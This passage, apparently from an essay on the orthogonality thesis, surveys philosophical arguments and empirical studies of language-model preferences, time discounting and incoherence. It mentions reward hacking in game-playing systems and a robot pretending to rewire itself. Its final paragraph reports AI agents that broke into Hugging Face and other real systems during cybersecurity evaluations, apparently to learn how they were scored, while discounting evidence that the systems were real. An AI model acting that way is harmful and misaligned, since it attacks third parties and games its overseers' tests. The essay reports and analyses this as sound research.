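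*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that reason with probabilities instead, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. Its simplest proof compares two options for a robot. The robot could rewire itself at noon so that it will make paperclips all afternoon, or it could only pretend to rewire itself and then choose to make paperclips all afternoon. The two look the same to an observer, so a robot whose utility depends only on its outward behaviour values them equally and never strictly prefers to rewire itself. The proof holds whether the robot wants paperclips or something else.

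The proof depends on the assumption that only outward behaviour matters, which Demski and colleagues call fairness. Their example of an unfair world is one that punishes agents for being written in a particular programming language. The AI that made itself hate breaking promises so that Alice would be nice to it was also in an unfair situation, because Alice responded to its goal and not only to its behaviour.

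Tiling can rule out an agent's way of making decisions. In another example from Demski and colleagues, an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. One version of updateless decision theory considers each choice separately. If the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, it values red at $4 and green at $2, so it presses red. If it does this both times, it gets $5 instead of $10. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses both actions together, whether the prizes were dollars or paperclips.

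According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join this work, tiling rules out most existing decision theories. It is therefore quite a strict filter on ways of deciding, but it does not filter goals, because the agent's utility function can be anything as long as the situation is fair.

These results concern idealized agents. The most realistic theorem in *Understanding Trust* requires an agent to know how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Arbital reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a significant probability that only some goals can be stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. For example, an agent that retrains itself might be able to check goals about its own sensory data but not goals about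 the wider world, in which case human-friendly goals might not last. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* treats it as an open question how far such requirements hold when systems based on language models revise themselves many times.

### Selection of and selection for

If Christiano's possibility were correct, a test of stability would favour goals about sensory data even though sensory data wasn't part of the test. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew a distinction in 1984 that helps describe such cases. *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes the passage in which he illustrates it with one of his son's toys. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the child shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls fall to the bottom.

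Suppose all the smallest balls are green. The toy then collects green balls at the bottom, so there is selection of green balls. But there is selection only for small size, since the balls fall through the holes because they are small. *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes Sober's slogan that "selection of" does not imply "selection for".

To tell which property is being selected for, we can ask what would happen to a ball of the same size but a different colour. A small red ball would fall to the bottom too. The swapping argument applies the same test to goals. If we change a goal's content but keep its structure, it still passes the consistency tests, unless the content is about the agent. These tests therefore select for structure, and they select for content only in that exceptional case.

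They could still change which contents are common. Suppose 50 agents want wealth and 50 want friendship. Forty of the wealth-seekers are consistent, but only ten of the friendship-seekers are. If something eliminates every inconsistent agent, the proportion that wants wealth rises from 50 to 80 per cent. This matters for predicting what the surviving agents want, even though wanting wealth did not itself help an agent survive. By the swapping argument, the connection between wanting wealth and being consistent must come from how the agents were built or where they live, not from the test.

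But an agent that reflects can repair its preferences, unlike a ball in the toy, whose size is fixed. If the 50 inconsistent agents freeze their weights, they can all pass, and half the population will still want friendship. How much each of them wants now rather than later will depend on the day it froze its weights. So reflection may change the mixture of goals much less than eliminating inconsistent agents would.

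*What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) describes Sober's further view that natural selection can explain nothing about why an individual organism has the traits it does. Sorting balls with a toy likewise cannot explain why a particular ball is small. Reflection differs because it can explain why an agent that used to break its plans now keeps them. It doesn't follow that reflection explains why the agent wants friendship, which the agent may have wanted all along.

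### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

An agent might use something besides consistency to choose among goals that pass the consistency filters. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to see its various values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions.

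Ngo thinks this process balances simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving the values an agent already has. Utilitarians accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant because they care far more about simplicity. In other areas, people hardly care about simplicity. For example, they rarely feel a need to find a single principle behind their tastes in food.

Simplicity can favour some goals over others because some outcomes are easier to describe. On Ngo's account, an AI that valued both gaining people's trust and forming emotional connections with them might end up wanting influence over humans. One that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might end up wanting to be benevolent to other agents. If several values merge into one, the agent may find a value left outside needlessly complicated and may drop it.

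This is selection for content, but consistency alone doesn't require it. An agent can want ten unrelated things and give each a fixed weight without conflict between its preferences. It would need a separate reason to prefer a shorter list, or a training process that favours one. If it judges changes by its present goals, it will also refuse to drop one of them just to simplify itself, unless it gains more by those goals than it loses.

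Simplicity, used only to break ties, settles some of the cases that consistency leaves open. The woman choosing between $100 and $110 could switch to geometric discounting, but consistency doesn't determine which γ she should use. The simplest choice is arguably a γ of 1, which gives every date the same weight, and she would then wait for the $110. Simplicity doesn't help Alex, because the three rankings that would remove his cycle are equally simple.

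What counts as simple also depends on the concepts an agent has. Ngo thinks an AI's values will be simple relative to the concepts it already uses to predict the world. An agent with a concept of paperclips can describe one briefly, but an agent that knew only about atoms would need a very long description. Swapping the agent's concepts along with its outcomes would therefore reverse which goals are simpler. An agent's concepts aren't arbitrary, though, since an agent that has to predict people's behaviour will probably need the concept of a person.

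For this reason, Ngo doubts that an AI would simplify its values until it wanted only some trivial molecular pattern. A superintelligence would still have concepts at many levels, so maximizing power might be about as simple a goal for it as making that pattern, and human flourishing might not be much more complicated. Its earlier self would also find the molecular goal alien and have reason to resist it. He expects AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data.

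### Goals that change as beliefs improve

The swapping argument assumes a fixed list of outcomes, but an agent that learns more about the world may have to replace the list. Suppose a man's final goal is to keep his ancestors' souls at peace, and he comes to believe there are no souls. He might start caring about their graves, their reputations or their living descendants, or he might give up the goal. His old goal doesn't determine which he should do, and each of these new goals could be coherent.

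Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis (2024) generalizes from cases like this. She argues that some of an agent's values depend on its picture of what exists, so they change as that picture improves, though they need not all end up at the same point. On her view, an agent therefore does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. Goals would then be neither independent of intelligence nor fully determined by it, which is why the thesis calls them "oblique".

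The thesis is compatible with the swapping argument. The man gave up his goal because he learned something about the world, not because the goal failed a test of consistency. Time consistency applies only when an agent has learned nothing new. But anyone who assumes that an AI will keep its original goal through a long period of learning has to explain how the goal will survive changes in the concepts that define it.

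*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a forum essay, goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but argues that competition and self-improvement will favour agents that value intelligence itself. One of its examples is human curiosity, since an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics improved, which might put it at a disadvantage against rivals that simply pursued power.

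Working out what counts as a paperclip probably takes a maximizer some effort, but not much. It could do this occasionally and spend the rest of its time gaining power, as its rivals do. An agent that valued human welfare would have a harder version of the same problem, and even "intelligence" needs a definition that survives new discoveries. In addition, most of the selection in the essay's argument comes from competition. The essay concedes that an AI with a foolish goal might win before its rivals could stop it, but argues that keeping control would continue to require intelligence.

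### Possible, stable and likely goals

People who disagree about orthogonality are often arguing about different claims. One is that an intelligent agent with a given goal could exist. Another is that such an agent would keep the goal after reflecting on it. A third is that the AI systems people build are likely to have such goals.

Armstrong defends the first claim with a thought experiment. He imagines an agent with impossibly large computing power and some strange goal trying to design an AI that could run in our world and would pursue that goal. If the agent would succeed, such an AI can exist, even though the agent can't. Anyone who denies this must hold that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive would also fail to design one.

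He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. A less intelligent AI that wanted paperclips could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would form a superintelligent system that wanted paperclips. Anyone who rejects this would have to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that its predictions would be available only to agents with certain goals. This is a convincing argument that such a system could exist, but the system might not stay the same if it could rewrite itself.

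Armstrong distinguishes two ways orthogonality could fail for superintelligent AIs that people design. Either there is some large class of goals that none of them could have, which he calls incompleteness, or they would all end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. He finds convergence very unlikely, because a designer who wanted the AI to keep a different goal would have to fail to prevent it even after being warned. Faulty designs don't support convergence either, since random errors could just as easily make goals more varied. He thinks incompleteness is more plausible, and Christiano's doubt about goals that cannot be checked is an example of it.

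The swapping argument and the tiling results support the second claim for agents that are already coherent and whose goals concern the outside world. They have little bearing on the third, because nobody creates an AI by assigning utilities to outcomes at random. Armstrong notes that the first advanced AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, and that these will probably aim at a small range of goals. He thinks orthogonality matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

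One argument for orthogonality appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ descriptions, so it would be surprising if none described a mind that wanted paperclips. Arbital admits that the same reasoning suggests some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. The argument shows very little about which minds would work well, and nothing about which ones people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to this kind of inference from what is possible to what is likely.

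### When to stop reflecting

If many goals can survive reflection, it matters how an agent decides that it has reflected enough. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong (2015) discusses an agent that starts from its original values and keeps revising its morality until it no longer wants to change anything. This stopping rule does not refer to the original values. It requires only that the agent approve of its current morality by that morality's own standards, and many different moralities would meet this condition, including terrible ones.

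Mistakes make this worse. Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile respect for human cultures with respect for individual freedom. If she accidentally drops one value, the conflict disappears and she has no reason to restore that value. If each round of reflection carries a 1 per cent chance of losing her concern for cultures, there is a 63 per cent chance that she has lost it after 100 rounds. A consistency test would not detect the loss and might even show it as progress.

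A preference for simplicity would add to the danger, since one value is simpler than two. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested the opposite rule, that resolving a conflict should never make a morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had already proposed something similar. The rule would stop the woman from dropping her concern for cultures, but it would let her replace it with an equally complex concern for stamp collections.

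Armstrong also suggests keeping an agent from moving too far from its original values. Unlike a test of consistency or complexity, this rule refers to the content of those values, so it could protect both of the woman's concerns, but it would protect a paperclip maximizer's goal just as well.

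## Whether a dangerous AI must pass these tests

Smith and Korsgaard both allow that an agent can fall short of their standards and still act. On Smith's view, only ideal agents must want to help others and not to interfere with them. Korsgaard calls a bad action defective, but still an action. So even if both arguments succeed, a paperclip maximizer could fail both standards and still destroy a city to make paperclips.

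A powerful AI might not be an agent in Korsgaard's sense. For example, a program could list possible plans, predict how many paperclips each would produce and carry out the best one, without ever reflecting on whether it has a reason to make paperclips. Korsgaard might deny that such a program acts, but its effects would be the same.

Bostrom warns that questions about whether a system is rational or moral should not distract people from systems that fail these standards but are still very powerful. He also allows that a powerful system could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. Smith's argument would not apply to such a system, because he starts from an agent's capacities to form beliefs and realize desires.

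Bostrom adds that a superintelligent agent need not be fully rational about means and ends in every domain. A brilliant chemist, for example, may never manage to save for retirement. An agent whose plans always failed would achieve little, but an agent could be inconsistent in one area and still be dangerous.

### One notion of intelligence or two

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that an AI could be clever enough to be dangerous but unable to judge its own goals. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

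On their reading, an AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone could make an AI dangerous. A chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realize that getting more electricity or killing its opponents would help it win. People also look beyond the game, as when an adult lets a child win so that both of them enjoy playing. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that could look beyond the game would not also ask whether winning was worthwhile.

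They illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. According to the usual argument, it can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it supposedly cannot come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.

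The thought about consistency differs from the others. A Go player with circular preferences could notice that they were making it lose games, and so have a reason to change them. It might also come to value keeping promises if people would help only a player they could trust. It can reach both conclusions because they help it win, and neither gives it a reason to value anything above Go. The line between the two groups of thoughts is therefore less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest.

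Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that people can, but greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept a false one, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. If it means more suffering, the Go player can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and not care.

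The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström replied that an AI that switched for this reason would never have had making paperclips as its final goal, because it would have wanted to make them only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips.

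He thinks the assumption would fail if three things were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them acts on them. He is sceptical, but does not rule this out. He also describes a middle position, following a suggestion from Armstrong, in which an AI that revised its goals would end up with one of a limited number of possible goals. Designers would then need to find out which starting goals led to good results.

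Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even those three claims would give little reassurance. The third resembles moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. But internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent advice but isn't motivated to follow it. An internalist will say that he is not really making moral judgements, but this doesn't make him less knowledgeable or better behaved. The same is true of an AI that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips.

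Dung also points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of some reward as it can. Designers can choose the reward separately from the learning method. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this scored points, even though it was a senseless way to play. Skill and reward vary independently in such systems, but Dung leaves open whether every possible reward could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

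Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent AI could think about its goals. They observe that people often do this when two goals conflict and they must decide which matters more. An AI with many half-formed goals would face such conflicts too, and reflection might change it a great deal. A paperclip maximizer with one precise goal would have no conflict to resolve, and being able to examine its goal would not give it a standard for rejecting that goal.

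### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more general objection to constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if a constitutivist proves that nothing counts as an agent unless it aims to unify itself, someone could be content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks this aim. To persuade him, the constitutivist must give a reason to be an agent instead of a shmagent, and the nature of agency cannot supply one.

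Trying to checkmate the opponent is part of what it is to play chess, so someone who moves the pieces to make a pretty pattern isn't playing chess. But this is a criticism of him only if he has some reason to play.

Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that someone who gives up chess must do something else, and whatever she does will also be an exercise of agency. If she asks whether she should be an agent at all, she is looking for reasons, which is what agents do. So on his view, anyone who raises Enoch's question is already subject to the standards Enoch is questioning. Enoch rejects this reply because he thinks being unable to leave a game is not a reason to care about winning it.

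However strong the reply is against a person, it is much weaker against a machine. It works by catching out someone who asks for a reason, and the program that ranks plans by paperclips never asks for one. Engineers can also choose among many designs for a mind, while people have little choice about the kind they have. An AI that could rewrite itself might delete the aim of unifying itself if that aim interfered with making paperclips.

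The reply also depends on what counts as an "agent". If an agent is anything that chooses means to its ends, every dangerous planner is one, but the only standard it must meet as an agent is to choose means well. Korsgaard argues that an agent must value its own humanity, which is a much stronger requirement, but a planner can work without being an agent in this sense. Smith starts from something closer to the first definition, with two capacities that almost any planner has. But his conclusion applies only to ideal agents, and an AI can easily be an agent without being an ideal one.

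Language models complicate this a little, because they have learned from human writing to ask for reasons and give them. A model can produce the sentence "Why should I be an agent?" as easily as Enoch can. Whether doing so makes it a participant in the practice Ferrero describes depends partly on whether the reasons it gives affect what it does.

### Measuring what models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences are coherent. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices.

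Larger models came closer to having a single ranking. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss had decided every pair. In larger models, the value given to a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

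Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked these futures more, especially when the preference was strong. This resembles goal-content integrity, but the models were only rating descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues do not conclude that current models actively resist changes to their values.

Scores that fit one list of choices may fail to predict new choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this on 100 of the same outcomes. They had a model write three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each outcome, then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A tested model passed on a statement if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

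Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. But when the models compared the seven versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. The pass rate did not rise steadily with model size, for example among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models.

| GPT-5.4 model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
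| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single dip between neighbouring versions counts as a failure, so an 8 per cent chance of a dip at each of the six steps would be enough to bring the pass rate down to about 60 per cent. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 80.1 per cent, but its choices changed unusually little from version to version. The results are therefore evidence against near-perfect coherence, but they are a poor guide to which model is the most coherent.

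Models' preferences also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking some questions plainly and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they would trade one good for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

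A shift of that size could expose a model to a money pump even if its preferences had no cycles within any one task. Suppose it values one unit of A at 10 units of B while writing a news article, and at about 25 while writing a Reddit post. While writing the post, it would swap 25 units of B for one of A, and while writing the article, it would swap that unit back for 10 of B. It would end up with 15 fewer units of B, even though each trade matched its valuation at the time.

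Context may also explain the intransitive preferences reported in *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), which compares models' choices between values in moral dilemmas. Several models preferred tradition to conformity 70 per cent of the time and conformity to stimulation 80 per cent of the time, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. The paper attributes such patterns to cues in particular dilemmas, such as an association between stimulation and freedom.

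Even a coherent ranking need not be a set of goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used to build the rankings. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement when the outcome was high-ranked.

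The models could have done better work, since they produced the preferred entry 76.8 per cent of the time when urged to try hard. Harmful prizes made their work worse, so they were not ignoring the prize. Their rankings may still guide them when they choose between outcomes directly, as with the painting and the fire. But a paperclip maximizer would put more effort into an essay that earned it paperclips, and these models showed no such tendency.

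### How models discount the future

Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and worked out how much money each model would need to be willing to wait. The more capable the model, the better a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers and the worse a geometric one did. They left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. If capability brought time consistency, the geometric curve should have fitted more capable models better, at least when the weight a model gives a future sum depends only on the delay.

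Halevy's experiment with students showed that a hyperbolic curve from one set of answers does not by itself prove time inconsistency. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the choice that the woman with hyperbolic weights faced on day 0. A direct test of time consistency would have to repeat the question on day 30. But a model that nobody retrains will give much the same answer whenever it is asked, so its preferences are close to time-invariant. If it also discounts hyperbolically and acts on its answers, it will reverse some of its plans.

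How often it does so depends on how steeply it discounts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about money. Researchers usually score it by weighting each payment by 1/(1 + k × delay in days), where a higher k means less patience. The models had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people and 1 for the woman with the two payments.

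With a k of 0.005, an agent would wait for the $110 however soon the payments were due. It would reverse its choice between $100 on day 30 and a larger sum on day 31 only if the larger sum was between about $100.43 and $100.50. Over longer periods the inconsistency is large. The agent would want $2,825 in a year to give up $1,000 today, but would accept about $1,095 in eleven years instead of $1,000 in ten.

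Other results are less orderly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models tested did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew relative to the delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made one small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

They also tested a simpler skill. They told 30 models to judge an investment by a deadline between one and five years away. The models could choose $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only leading models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the smaller sum at least 95 per cent of the time. Capability seems to help models choose suitable means to an end that someone sets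 for them, although it does not make their discounting more geometric.

### Shared values and shared training

Larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study had preferences that were more coherent and also more similar to each other's. By the swapping argument, the lack of cycles in their preferences cannot explain why the models favour the same outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' overlapping training data is responsible.

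One of their experiments supports this. They retrained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. It still named its highest-scoring option in 30 per cent of open-ended questions, down from 36.6 per cent. Training had changed what the model preferred while leaving much of the structure in place. The experiment used one model and one set of values, so it does not show that any values would have worked as well.

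Training may also explain where models lack coherence. Ajavi and colleagues found pass rates of around 40 per cent on religion and personal freedom. On life and species, the rates were 68 per cent without reasoning and 89 per cent with it. The researchers suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

The hyperbolic curves may also come from imitating people, who discount in this way and write about it. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes one exchange in which a model justified its choice by saying that people often show hyperbolic discounting. Models' explanations of their own choices are weak evidence about what caused them, but imitation could easily produce hyperbolic curves, and pressure towards time consistency is very unlikely to.

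A more direct test would be to train models from scratch on texts expressing different but equally coherent values. If the models' values still converged as the models got larger, shared data could not fully explain the convergence.

### Errors that follow no goal

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, rather than as a poor fit between preferences. It divides error into squared bias, which comes from mistakes that repeat across attempts, and variance, which comes from mistakes that change between them. Incoherence is variance as a share of the total. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors follow no pattern scores 1.

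They usually ran each task at least 30 times, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models, all from 2025, included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

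Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The models seemed to learn what to aim at sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

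This measure can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If squared bias falls from 50 to 2 and variance from 50 to 8, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the model's answers scatter far less. A model can also have perfectly coherent preferences and act on them erratically. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an AI acting in the world often cannot undo its first attempt.

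The tasks also had clear right answers, and training had not taught the models to avoid those answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if designers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the paperclip maximizer, whose designers rewarded the wrong thing.

An AI can cause harm before it has a coherent goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic (September 2026) described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* four cases in which Claude models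 broke into real systems during tests. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. None of these findings shows that the models had stable goals they would have endorsed on reflection.
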